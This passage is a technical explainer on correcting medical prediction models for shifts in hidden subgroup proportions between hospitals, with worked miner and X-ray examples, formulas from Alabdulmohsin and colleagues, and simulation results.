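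Only one thing has changed between the hospitals, but neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the change. Covariate shift requires the chance of severe arthritis given this X-ray to be the same at both hospitals, but it is 42% at P and 74% at Q. Label shift requires X-rays of severe cases to have the same distribution at both, but 69% of patients with severe arthritis have a spur at P and 93% do at Q.

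In a trained bottleneck model, this correction leaves the concept predictor g and the label predictor f unchanged and adjusts only the concept probabilities passed from g to f. But the formula averages p(y | c) over whole concept values, whereas many networks feed the estimated probabilities straight into f. The two calculations give the same result only if f is linear.

The number of weights is a bigger problem, because with several concepts, c stands for a combination of them, and each combination needs its own weight. For d yes-or-no concepts there can be 2^d weights, which is 1,024 for ten concepts and about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird data. Far fewer combinations occur in practice, and after the majority vote within species, the bird data have at most 200, one per species. If the concepts were independent in both populations, each weight would be a product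 of d ratios, one per concept, but concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints tend to occur together.

The assumption that p(y | c) stays fixed is also doubtful when patients differ. It is false in the knee-replacement example. Reweighting by concept prevalence there would not change P's error for any patient whose joint was clearly narrowed, so the correction has to include the group.

### When the source recorded the group

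Alabdulmohsin and colleagues begin with an easier version of their problem, in which each patient's group is recorded in P but not in Q. They note that this can happen with sensitive demographic categories, which may be available for training but not when the model is in use. Within each group, the distribution of the other variables stays the same, and only the group frequencies change, from p(u) to q(u).

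The derivation starts by splitting the prediction at Q by group. Within a group the relation of label to input is the same at both hospitals, so

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_u q(y \mid x, u)\,q(u \mid x) = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\,q(u \mid x).$$

Bayes' rule then gives q(u | x) in the same way as it gave q(c | x) above, because each group's X-rays look the same at both hospitals. The result is the subgroup adjustment formula:

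$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\;p(u \mid x)\;\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

The team can learn the first two factors from P's records. The formula allows the label to depend on the input in any way within a group, so the team needs concepts only when P's records do not give the group either.

A new example with invented numbers shows each step. The patients have a persistent cough. The input is whether a chest X-ray shows a shadow, the label is whether the patient has a certain lung disease, and the group is whether the patient ever worked in a mine. Former miners make up 10% of patients at P and 90% at Q.

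| | Never a miner | Former miner |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a shadow | 40% | 80% |
| Disease rate with a shadow | 20% | 80% |
| Disease rate without a shadow | 10% | 60% |

At P, 8% of all patients are miners with a shadow (0.1 × 0.8) and 36% are other patients with a shadow (0.9 × 0.4), so the chance that a patient with a shadow was a miner is 8/44, or about 18%. For this patient, P's predictor gives 0.182 × 0.8 + 0.818 × 0.2 = 0.309. The weights for Q are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for miners and 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111 for everyone else. Multiplying the chances at P by these weights gives 0.182 × 9 = 1.636 for miners and 0.818 × 0.111 = 0.091 for everyone else, which rescale to 94.7% and 5.3%. The adjusted prediction is 0.947 × 0.8 + 0.053 × 0.2 = 0.768.

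For a patient without a shadow, the chance of having been a miner is 3.6% at P and, after the same reweighting, 75% at Q. The prediction rises from 0.118 at P to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475 at Q.

| Predicted chance of disease at Q | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| P's predictor, unadapted | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| P's predictor with the true label-shift weights | 80.3% | 55.0% |
| Subgroup adjustment (equal to the true rate) | 76.8% | 47.5% |

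### Finding the weights without labels or groups from Q

The calculation used q(u), the share of former miners at Q, which Q's records do not contain. The team can infer it from the X-rays. If a share s of Q's patients are former miners, the share of X-rays with a shadow must be 0.4(1 − s) + 0.8s. The team finds shadows on 76% of Q's X-rays, so s = 0.9.

The general method comes from Lipton and colleagues, who devised it for label shift and call it black box shift estimation. They take any fixed predictor f and look only at how often it gives each output. Since f works from the X-ray alone, and patients with a given label have the same kinds of X-ray at both sites, f gives each output equally often for them at both sites. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues put the group in the label's place. For every output j,

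$$q\big(f(X)=j\big) = \sum_u p\big(f(X)=j,\;U=u\big)\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}.$$

The left side comes from Q's unlabelled X-rays, the joint probabilities come from P's records, and the ratios are the unknowns. In the example, f just reports whether there is a shadow, and the two equations are

$$0.76 = 0.36\,w_0 + 0.08\,w_1, \qquad 0.24 = 0.54\,w_0 + 0.02\,w_1,$$

with the solution w₀ = 1/9 and w₁ = 9. For this step, f can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its outputs differ enough between groups for the equations to have a single solution. Every group present at Q must also occur at P.

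The less the outputs differ between miners and others, the more X-rays the team needs. With 500 X-rays from Q, the measured share with shadows would typically be off by about two percentage points. Dividing by the 40-point gap between miners and others gives an error of about five points in the estimated share of miners. If the estimate were 85% instead of 90%, the predictions would be 75.1% and 42.7% instead of 76.8% and 47.5%, which is tolerable. But if 45% of miners had shadows instead of 80%, the gap would be only 5 points, the typical error in the share would be more than 40 points, and the estimate would be useless.

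Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that has this form. With n labelled cases from the source, m unlabelled cases from the target and k classes, the estimated weights satisfy, with high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{w}-w\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

where C is a constant and σ, the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint probabilities, is small when the outputs barely distinguish the classes. The bound also grows with the weights themselves. They therefore recommend building a source dataset in which all classes are equally common. The same advice applies to groups. If half of P's patients had been miners, the squared length of the weight vector would be about 3.3 instead of 81.

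A second way to find the weights is to start with a guess and improve it repeatedly. The team starts with P's share of miners, 10%, and uses the adjustment to compute each Q patient's chance of having been a miner. The average of these chances is a new estimate of Q's share, about 15%. Repeating the step gives 21%, and the estimate approaches 90% with further repetitions. Lemberger and Panico present this method, known as the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, for labels. It usually needs less data than the equations above, but it depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of belonging to a class must belong to it. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports simulations in which EM's estimate of label prevalence got worse as calibration did, especially when the model was underconfident, but stayed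 much closer to the truth than the uncorrected estimate.

The final predictions depend on good calibration however the team finds the weights, because the adjustment formula multiplies p(u | x) and p(y | x, u) directly. A weight of 9 turns a small error in the estimated chance that someone is a miner into a large one.

Lipton and colleagues use their weights to retrain the predictor. The adjustment formula instead applies the weights to the probabilities the model produces, so the models trained at P don't have to change. If a third hospital finds shadows on 60% of its X-rays, half of its patients must be former miners. The weights are then 5 and 0.56, and the predictions become 60% for patients with a shadow and 22.5% for those without.

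### Do the standard corrections always fail?

In their 2022 preprint, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that correcting for covariate shift or label shift always leaves an error when the group proportions change. The claim about covariate shift fails if the label doesn't depend on the group once the input is known. The argument about label shift has a different gap. They show that the label-shift estimate differs from the truth by

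$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\sum_u \big(r_y - w_u\big)\;p(u,y \mid x),$$

where r_y = q(y)/p(y) is the label's weight and w_u = q(u)/p(u) is the group's. They then prove that the brackets can't all be zero unless nothing has changed. If every group's ratio equalled the same number, that number would have to be 1, because the group shares sum to one in both populations. This is correct, but it doesn't make the sum non-zero. Some brackets are positive and others negative, so the terms can cancel.

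To see when they do, it helps to write the true answer as a correction to P's predictor:

$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(U)}{p(U)}\,\Big|\,x,y\right].$$

The right factor for a label is the average group weight among source patients with both that label and that X-ray. Label-shift correction uses q(y)/p(y), the average among all source patients with that label, so it is exact if the X-ray is unrelated to the group among patients with the same label. Using P's predictor unchanged amounts to giving every label the same factor.

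In the mining example it is related. The right correction gives "disease" 7.4 times the weight of "no disease" for patients with a shadow and 6.8 times for those without one. The label-shift correction uses 9.1 for everyone, so it overestimates the risk for both groups. Its predictions average 74% over Q's patients, although it started from the true disease rate of 70%.

The bone-spur example fits the same formula, with the concept as the group, and shows errors cancelling at one input. Label-shift weights with the true label frequencies happen to give exactly the right answer, 74%, for the blurred X-ray. But they give 46% instead of 42% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of a spur, and 30% instead of 10% for one that certainly shows no spur. An unadapted predictor can also be right by accident if there are at least three groups. Suppose that for some X-ray the disease rates in three groups are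 10%, 50% and 90%, and the groups' shares change from 20%, 60% and 20% at P to 40%, 20% and 40% at Q. The overall rate is 50% at both.

Such coincidences can mislead anyone who compares methods on a single target. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a similar problem in experiments on estimating label frequencies. When the relation between input and label also changed, this could partly offset a method's bias and so make the worse method look better.

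The preprint assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the assumed causal diagram makes them so. In that diagram the group affects input, concepts and label, so faithfulness excludes the cases in which a standard correction is exact for all patients. The error can still happen to be zero at a particular input, and real data can come close enough to an excluded case for the error to be negligible. The 2023 conference version by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues keeps both error formulas but drops the claim that the errors are never zero.

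A team may be able to tell from unlabelled data that label shift is the wrong assumption. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source inputs by the estimated label ratios and checking whether they then resemble the target inputs. In the mining example, reweighting by even the true label ratios gives shadows on 58% of Q's X-rays, compared with the 76% observed. The estimated disease rate is a clearer sign of the problem. At P, 67% of diseased patients and 38% of healthy ones have shadows, so no mixture of the two can reach 76%, and solving the equations gives a disease rate of 130%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, which here would mean predicting disease for every patient with certainty.

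Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compare the corrections on 10,000 simulated cases. One group makes up 10% of the source cases and 90% of the target cases. The subgroup adjustment in the table below had group labels only for the source cases. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUROC on target | Accuracy on target |
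|---|---|---|
| Trained on source, unadapted | 0.686 | 79.7% |
| Covariate-shift weights | 0.327 | 92.0% |
| True label-shift weights | 0.685 | 82.9% |
| Estimated label-shift weights | 0.679 | 58.8% |
| Subgroup adjustment | 0.917 | 93.2% |
| Trained on target labels | 0.919 | 93.4% |

The subgroup adjustment nearly matched a model trained on labels from the target. Estimated label-shift weights did much worse than the true weights, as expected when the estimator's assumption is false. Even the true weights left the AUROC almost unchanged, because for a yes-or-no label they multiply every case's odds by the same factor, which can't change the ranking. One measure isn't enough to judge a method. Covariate-shift weighting had an accuracy close to the best but ranked cases worse than chance, which can happen when one label is much more common than the other.

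These results show what the formula can do in favourable conditions. The researchers designed the simulation so that the groups differed strongly in how the label related to the input, and so that the input did not fully reveal either the group or the label. The adjusted model also did worse than the unadapted one on the source, with an AUROC of 0.784 compared with 0.956. A hospital that overestimated how much its patients differed from P's could lose accuracy by adjusting.

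### When the label also changes within each group

The subgroup formula assumes that former miners have the same disease rate at both hospitals. If the mines near Q had better ventilation, the rate there might be half as high, and the formula would overestimate it. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, allow for this by treating the label y and a recorded attribute z, such as sex or occupation, as one combined label. They assume that p(x | y, z) stays fixed while the frequencies of the combinations change in any way. The correction is

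$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_z p(y,z \mid x)\,\frac{q(y,z)}{p(y,z)}.$$

If the disease rate in each group is constant, the ratio reduces to q(z)/p(z), which gives the subgroup formula. So when the source data includes the group, Sun and colleagues' version covers every case that the subgroup formula covers, as well as others. In the ventilation example, it requires only that X-rays of diseased miners look the same as before, and that the same is true for the other three combinations of disease status and group.

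The extra freedom makes the weights harder to find, because two labels and two groups leave three unknown shares instead of one, and the share of X-rays with a shadow gives only one equation. The input has to contain enough information to distinguish all four combinations of label and group. The task is easier if Q does record the group, because the team can then solve a separate label-shift problem in each group, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proposes. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) instead assumes an exponential formula for how the target differs from the source. This approach requires the formula to be correct and the two populations to overlap sufficiently.

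Sun and colleagues train a network to predict the combined label, calibrate it on held-out source data and estimate the new frequencies by EM. They also adjust for how common each combination is during training, so the network gains less from using the attribute as a shortcut to the label. They tested this on coloured digits and on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. For the X-rays, the label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the attribute was the patient's sex. The source data had a strong artificial link between sex and effusion, and the 21 target sets ranged from the same link to its reverse.

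The ordinary model got steadily worse as the link between sex and disease weakened and then reversed. Models trained to ignore sex performed about equally well on every target. The adapted model matched them where sex and disease were unrelated and did better where they were linked in either direction. In those cases, knowing the patient's probable sex helped it judge an unclear X-ray. This worked partly because sex was easier to recognise than the disease, with an AUROC of 0.973 compared with 0.861. The researchers made all the target sets by resampling one collection, which guaranteed their assumption that p(x | y, z) stays the same. That assumption could be false between two real hospitals if they use different scanners.

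They also tried four standard benchmarks whose target data they didn't construct. The table gives average accuracy and the share of the most common combination of label and attribute, which roughly indicates how much the mix changed.

| Data | Most common combination, source → target | Ordinary training | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour; sex) | 44 → 49% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Waterbirds (bird type; background) | 73 → 39% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
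| MultiNLI (logical relation; negation words) | 49 → 49% | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments (toxicity; mention of a minority) | 55 → 65% | 88.0% | 85.0% |

Adaptation helped on Waterbirds, where the mix of cases changed most. It made little difference on two other datasets and lowered the score on CivilComments by three points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ordinarily trained model did well on CivilComments because it had specialised in the most common combination, which became even more common.

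This Waterbirds source includes some waterbirds on land. The version that Choi and colleagues used has none, so reweighting would be impossible because the weight for that combination would require dividing by zero. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) addresses such a missing combination (see *What if more than one part of the data changes?*).

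Sun and colleagues regard the assumption that p(x | y, z) stays fixed as the main weakness of their method. Recording more attributes makes the assumption more plausible but also multiplies the number of combinations, just as adding concepts does. The method also needs the attribute in the source data, though perhaps not for every case. In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues removed up to 90% of the attribute values, filled the gaps with a model trained on the rest and still got good results on the benchmarks. That model needs some recorded values to learn from, so a hospital that never asked about its patients' occupations could not use it to fill them in.

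## What if the group behind the change was never recorded?

The subgroup adjustment formula still holds when nobody has recorded the group, but the team can no longer take its factors directly from P's records. The formula needs each group's share among source patients with a given X-ray, each group's disease rate for that X-ray, and the change in each group's share between the hospitals. In 2023 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved that if P's records also contain a concept and a proxy (a noisy indicator of the group), they determine the first two factors, and together with Q's X-rays they determine the third. Q still has to supply only unlabelled X-rays.

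The result is an identification theorem, meaning that under its assumptions, the distributions the team can observe determine q(y | x) uniquely. The proof also provides an algorithm for computing q(y | x), but no error bound, so it doesn't establish how many patients a hospital would need.

### What P records and what the team assumes

Suppose again that the patients have a persistent cough, but that P never asked whether they had worked in a mine. The numbers below are new. For each patient, P recorded whether the X-ray shows a shadow (X), whether a radiologist noted lung scarring (C), whether the patient has the disease (Y), and whether the patient lives in the old mining district (W). Most former miners live there and most other patients don't, so the address is a proxy for the group U. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues similarly suggest using a patient's region as a proxy for income.

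In their causal graph, arrows run from U to each of the other four variables. One more arrow runs from X to C and another from C to Y. There is no arrow between X and Y, and W has no connection except to U. The missing arrows imply two independences:

$$W \perp (X, C, Y) \mid U, \qquad Y \perp (X, W) \mid (C, U).$$

The first assumption means that former miners who live in the district have the same X-rays, scarring and disease rate as former miners who live elsewhere, and that the other patients don't differ by address either. This would be false if dust from the old workings blew over the district, because living there would then affect the lungs of people who never went underground. The second assumption includes mediation, so among former miners with scarring, those with a shadow are no more likely to have the disease than those without one.

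The theorem for discrete data has four assumptions, A1 to A4. A1 is that the data follow this graph and satisfy faithfulness, with X, C, Y and W observed at P and only X at Q. A2 is latent subgroup shift, meaning that only the group shares differ between the hospitals. A3 requires X and W each to have at least as many categories as there are groups, so a yes-or-no address can't separate three groups.

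A4 lists the conditions that the algebra requires. As with recorded groups, every group at Q must also occur at P. The groups must differ enough in the recorded variables for each set of equations to have a single solution. Among patients with the same concept value, the disease rate must also differ from group to group.

A team that never recorded the groups may not know how many there are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest assuming as many groups as the proxy has categories, and using fewer categories if the team believes there are fewer groups. With exact probabilities, the team could find the number of groups from the rank of a matrix, but sampling noise makes that rank hard to determine from real records.

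### Why the direction of the arrows doesn't matter

The result doesn't depend on the order of the causal arrows, as Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022) noted in *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies*, an earlier workshop version of the work. They drew one graph with X → C → Y and another with Y → C → X, with U acting on every variable in both. For X-rays, the second order is more natural to think of, because the image can't cause scarring, whereas disease can cause scarring that appears as a shadow on the image.

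The reason is that the two graphs allow exactly the same distributions. Within a group,

$$p(x \mid u)\,p(c \mid x,u)\,p(y \mid c,u) \;=\; p(c \mid u)\,p(x \mid c,u)\,p(y \mid c,u) \;=\; p(y \mid u)\,p(c \mid y,u)\,p(x \mid c,u).$$

The expression on the left follows the first graph and the one on the right follows the second. The middle expression is symmetric in X and Y, and it also describes a third possibility, in which the concept causes both. Because the three expressions are equal, the algorithm works unchanged for the second graph, although Kusner and colleagues say that this graph requires swapping X and Y in one step.

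The method does exclude a graph in which X and Y both point to C. This could happen if the radiologist already knew the diagnosis and noted scarring whenever either the film or the diagnosis suggested it. A patient with a note but no shadow would then be especially likely to have the disease, so X and Y would be related among patients with the same concept value, and mediation would fail. The team therefore needs to know how people recorded the concepts, even if it can ignore what causes what in the lung.

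### Finding the groups in P's records

The algorithm starts with patients who share one concept value. Among patients with scarring, suppose the true figures are as follows.

| Patients with scarring | Never a miner | Former miner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these patients | 50% | 50% |
| Lives in the district (W = 1) | 20% | 70% |
| Shadow on the X-ray (X = 1) | 40% | 80% |
| Has the disease (Y = 1) | 20% | 80% |

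The team can't see the columns. It sees only that 45% of these patients live in the district, 60% have a shadow, 32% have both, and so on. But within each column, address, shadow and disease are unrelated, so any association between them must come from mixing the two groups.

This can be enough because the data give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns. The three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, whose proportions must sum to one, and the unknowns are one group share and six rates. Address and shadow alone would give three proportions for five unknowns. The label supplies the missing information, but only because the concept is held fixed. If the team pooled patients with and without scarring, shadow and disease would be related even within a group.

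The team arranges the proportions in two matrices. The first, A, describes all patients with scarring. The second, B, has the same entries, except that each one counts only patients who also have the disease:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1 & p(W{=}1\mid c)\\ p(X{=}1\mid c) & p(X{=}1,W{=}1\mid c)\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0.45\\ 0.6 & 0.32\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0.30\\ 0.36 & 0.232\end{bmatrix}.$$

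Since the variables are independent within a group, each matrix is a product of simpler ones:

$$A = R^\top M S, \qquad B = R^\top M \Lambda S.$$

Here R holds the groups' shadow rates, M their shares, S their rates of living in the district, and Λ their disease rates. The matrices M and Λ have zeros off the diagonal, and R and S each have a first column of ones. A and B differ only by Λ, so multiplying B by the inverse of A cancels R and M:

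$$A^{-1}B = S^{-1}\Lambda S = \begin{bmatrix}-0.04 & -0.168\\ 1.2 & 1.04\end{bmatrix}.$$

This is an eigendecomposition. A left eigenvector is a row of numbers that a matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Multiplying the row [1, 0.2] by this matrix gives [0.2, 0.04], which is 0.2 times the original row. Multiplying [1, 0.7] gives [0.8, 0.56], which is 0.8 times the original. The eigenvalues, 0.2 and 0.8, are the two disease rates. The second entries of the eigenvectors, 0.2 and 0.7, are the rates of living in the district. An eigenvector can have any length, but here the first entry of each must be 1, which fixes the scale.

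The calculation separates the groups without labeling them, so the result doesn't show that the group with the 70% rate consists of former miners. The team may not even know that mining separates the groups. This doesn't affect the prediction, because the adjustment formula sums over the groups and their order doesn't change the sum.

This step also needs A4's condition on disease rates. If half of each group had the disease, B would be half of A. A⁻¹B would then halve every row of numbers, so every row would be an eigenvector and the team couldn't pick out the right two.

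The decomposition comes from causal inference. *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) studies how to estimate the effect of one variable on another when an unrecorded third variable influences both. As Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report the result, a proxy makes it possible to identify the effect of C on Y when X, W and U have the same number of categories. They observed that the same steps recover every distribution involving the groups, which is more than the causal effect requires.

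### From the proxy to a prediction at Q

The remaining steps use all of P's patients, with or without scarring. A third of them have a shadow. Of those with a shadow, 40% live in the mining district, compared with 25% of those without one. Since 20% of one group and 70% of the other live there, the share s of former miners among patients with a shadow must satisfy 0.2(1 − s) + 0.7s = 0.40, which gives s = 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.1 for patients without a shadow. In matrix form, with columns for the values of X, this step is

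$$p(U \mid X) = p(W \mid U)^{-1}\,p(W \mid X).$$

Next the team finds the weights from Q's X-rays, as it would if P had recorded the groups. Shadows appear on 58.3% of Q's X-rays, so they are 1.75 times as common as at P, while X-rays without a shadow are 0.625 times as common. The two equations are

$$1.75 = 0.6\,w_0 + 0.4\,w_1, \qquad 0.625 = 0.9\,w_0 + 0.1\,w_1,$$

and their solution is w₀ = 0.25 and w₁ = 4. Former miners make up 20% of P's patients, so they make up 80% of Q's.

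The team also needs the disease rate in each group for each kind of X-ray. At P, 45.6% of patients with a shadow who live in the district have the disease, compared with 21.6% of those with a shadow who live elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, 70% of the district patients with a shadow are former miners, as are 20% of the others. Writing a for the disease rate among former miners with a shadow and b for the rate among other patients with a shadow,

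$$0.7a + 0.3b = 0.456, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.216,$$

so a is 60% and b is 12%. For patients without a shadow, the same method gives 45% and 11%. The adjustment formula then combines these rates with the group shares and weights.

| Predicted chance of disease at Q | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| P's predictor, unadapted | 31.2% | 14.4% |
| Adjusted with the reconstructed groups | 55.9% | 32.8% |

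The adjusted figures equal the true rates at Q, although neither hospital recorded who had been a miner. The team also didn't need addresses or notes about scarring from Q.

### What the concept and the proxy contribute

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues explain why the concepts and the proxy both matter by considering records that lack one of them. If the records have concepts but no proxy, even the causal effects cannot be identified without further assumptions. If they have a proxy but no concepts, earlier methods need outside information about how the proxy relates to the group. The team would have to observe the group for some patients, know p(w | u) from another source, or assume a range of plausible values for it.

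The algorithm uses the concept only in the decomposition, to find that 20% of one group and 70% of the other live in the district. If the team already had those figures from a local survey, it could skip the decomposition and ignore the notes about scarring.

Adding an arrow from X to Y to the graph breaks mediation, and adding any arrow between the proxy W and the other recorded variables breaks the first independence. Some methods for estimating the effect of C on Y allow an arrow from W to Y, but they don't recover p(w | u). Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that their method needs the proxy to be fully independent within groups.

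A team without a recorded proxy might try to construct one. Yue and colleagues (2021), in *Transporting causal mechanisms for unsupervised domain adaptation*, trained networks to translate source inputs into target inputs and back, and used the results to generate proxies. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues object that such a procedure is not guaranteed to recover how the group influences the proxies, the input and the label, which is necessary to correct for the group.

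These arguments concern causal effects and the reconstruction of the groups. Predicting the label at Q is a smaller task, and for discrete data the concept turns out to be unnecessary. The team can instead look for a score h(w), one number for each value of the proxy, whose average among source patients with X-ray x equals the change in how common that X-ray is:

$$\sum_w h(w)\,p(w \mid x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

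In the example, the score is 6.25 for patients who live in the district and −1.25 for those who don't. Its average among former miners is 0.7 × 6.25 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 4, and among other patients it is 0.2 × 6.25 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.25. These are the group weights. The match is no accident. The address is unrelated to the X-ray within each group, so if the X-rays distinguish the groups well enough, only the true weights can satisfy the equation. The score can therefore stand in for the weights when the team averages over source patients:

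$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \sum_w h(w)\,p(y, w \mid x).$$

For a patient with a shadow, this gives (6.25 × 0.4 × 0.456 − 1.25 × 0.6 × 0.216) / 1.75 = 0.559, the same 55.9% as before. The calculation uses no concept and doesn't assume mediation. It requires only conditions that the theorem already places on the proxy and the X-ray. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are not necessary. Predicting discrete labels requires none of their assumptions about the concept.

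The concept lets the team reconstruct the hidden group. They can estimate that 80% of Q's patients belong to one group, and that this group's disease rate is 60% when there is a shadow. A hospital might want those figures to judge whether the correction is plausible. Other methods, with and without concepts, avoid the reconstruction (see *Can the correction be made without reconstructing the hidden group?*).

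### Weak proxies and small samples

To invert A, the team must divide by its determinant, which is 1 × 0.32 − 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.05. This number is the covariance between address and shadow among patients with scarring. With two groups it equals

$$\det A = p(U{=}0\mid c)\;p(U{=}1\mid c)\;\times\;\text{gap in } W\;\times\;\text{gap in } X,$$

or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 in the example. A determinant near zero magnifies sampling errors. The determinant is small if the proxy barely distinguishes the groups, if the X-rays of the two groups hardly differ once the concept is fixed, or if one group is rare among patients with that concept value.

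A determinant estimated from the records of about 600 patients with scarring would typically be off by about 0.01. Suppose the records show that 33% of these patients have both a shadow and an address in the district, when the true figure is 32%, and that every other entry in A and B is exact. The decomposition then puts the rates of living in the district at 13% and 69% instead of 20% and 70%. After the next steps, this one-point error leads to an estimate that 118% of Q's patients are former miners.

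If only 50% of former miners lived in the district, compared with 40% of other patients, the determinant would be 0.01. An error of 0.01 could then double it or reduce it to zero, in which case A would have no inverse.

The final prediction can be more stable than the reconstructed groups. In the example with the 118% share, the algorithm still predicts 55.9% for patients with a shadow, as long as the team leaves the impossible share unchanged. The estimate of p(w | u) cancels out when X, W and U have the same number of categories, so the algorithm gives the same result as the score h(w). If the team replaces the negative weight for other patients with zero, the errors no longer cancel and the prediction drops to 53%.

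A weak proxy also makes the calculation without concepts less reliable. To find the score, the team divides by the difference in district residence between patients with and without a shadow. That difference is 15 percentage points in the example but would be 3 points with the weaker proxy. Small errors in the observed rates would then have five times the effect.

The team can't test the assumptions directly, but the decomposition allows a partial check. Within each group, the rate of living in the district doesn't depend on scarring, so repeating the calculation for patients without scarring should give 20% and 70% again. A clear difference would mean that at least one assumption is false, though agreement wouldn't prove them all true. The second estimate would be less precise, because only one in eight patients without scarring is a former miner and the determinant for these patients is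 0.017.

### Continuous data

When X and W are continuous, the team can't list every combination in a finite matrix. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replace A and B with functions based on the densities p(x, w | c) and p(y, x, w | c). The number of groups is still finite, so an eigendecomposition can still yield one curve p(w | u) for each group.

Assumptions A5 and A6 replace A3. For at least one concept value, the groups' distributions of X must be linearly independent, and so must their distributions of W. The paper states this for pairs of groups, but with three or more groups the proof needs the stronger condition that no group's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. The team must also be able to find values of x, as many as there are groups, that give the equations for the weights a single solution. With continuous inputs this is usually easy, because the team can pick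 a typical example from each group.

Estimating the densities is the harder part. The researchers approximated them with bell-shaped curves centred on the true group means from their simulation. A hospital would not know those means. An X-ray also has thousands of pixels, and estimating a density over that many variables is impractical.

### A neural network in place of the decomposition

For larger data, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a Wasserstein autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case into a hidden code and reconstructs the case from it. Here the code is an estimated group Ũ. The encoder takes all four source variables and estimates the probability of each group. Four decoders then try to reproduce the data, and each receives only the variables that the causal graph allows:

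$$p(y \mid c,\tilde u)\;p(c \mid x,\tilde u)\;p(x \mid \tilde u)\;p(w \mid \tilde u)\;p(\tilde u).$$

The decoder for the label, for example, sees the concepts and the estimated group but not the X-ray. Training minimises the weighted sum of the four reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the estimated groups close to equally common:

$$\beta_Y\ell_Y + \beta_C\ell_C + \beta_X\ell_X + \beta_W\ell_W + D\big(\hat p(\tilde U)\,\|\,\bar p(\tilde U)\big).$$

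After the encoder assigns a group to every source case, the team trains ordinary classifiers to estimate p(ũ | x) and p(y | x, ũ). It then finds the weights from Q's inputs and applies the adjustment formula.

The theorem supports this approach only in part. It implies that any model that satisfies the assumptions and matches the source data exactly will predict correctly at Q, but it does not guarantee that training will find such a model. The researchers also allowed the model ten groups in the experiments, although the data had two and the proxy had two categories. A two-category proxy can't identify ten groups, so the theorem doesn't cover the fitted model. They report that more groups worked better in practice, that several training choices affected the fit, and that models of this kind are known to fail in other causal problems.

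### How the methods did in simulations

The first test, by Kusner and colleagues, used discrete data with three groups. One group's share fell from 55% of the source population to 22% of the target, and another's rose by the same amount. Sample sizes ranged from 500 to a million cases in each population. Even with small samples, the unadapted predictor's error was nearly three times the method's or more. With large samples, the method did as well as estimating q(y | x) directly from labelled target data.

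The main comparisons in the 2023 paper use the same simulation as the test with known groups, in which one group grows from 10% of cases to 90%. Each case has two continuous inputs, three yes-or-no concepts, a yes-or-no proxy and a yes-or-no label. To test the discrete algorithm, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues first sorted the inputs into two clusters. Adaptation reduced the root mean square error of the estimated probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056, compared with 0.004 when estimating directly from target labels. In this two-by-two case, the concept cancels out of the algorithm as written, so the improvement is evidence only for the usefulness of the proxy.

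The next table covers the continuous inputs. Four rows repeat the comparison for known groups, and the autoencoder rows are new. Cross-entropy measures the error in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | AUROC on target | Accuracy on target | Cross-entropy on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on source, unadapted | 0.686 | 79.7% | 0.398 |
| Covariate-shift weights | 0.327 | 92.0% | 0.421 |
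| Estimated label-shift weights | 0.679 | 58.8% | 0.846 |
| Unstructured autoencoder | 0.673 | 79.4% | 0.393 |
| Structured autoencoder | 0.813 | 89.2% | 0.253 |
| Subgroup adjustment, group known | 0.917 | 93.2% | 0.164 |

The structured autoencoder closes a little over half of the AUROC gap between the unadapted predictor and the adjustment with known groups. Its accuracy is nearly three points below that of covariate-shift weighting, which has by far the worst AUROC. The autoencoder's AUROC also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.037.

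The structured autoencoder seems to correct too little. A predictor that fits the target should do worse on the source, and the adjustment with known groups did much worse there. The autoencoder's AUROC on the source falls only from 0.956 to 0.943.

The researchers also varied the quality of the proxy. In the noisiest setting, which the table uses, the proxy matches the true group in 84% of cases. But the second group makes up only 10% of the source, so just 37% of the source cases that the proxy assigns to that group belong there. In the other two settings, the proxy is right about 98% and 99.9% of the time.

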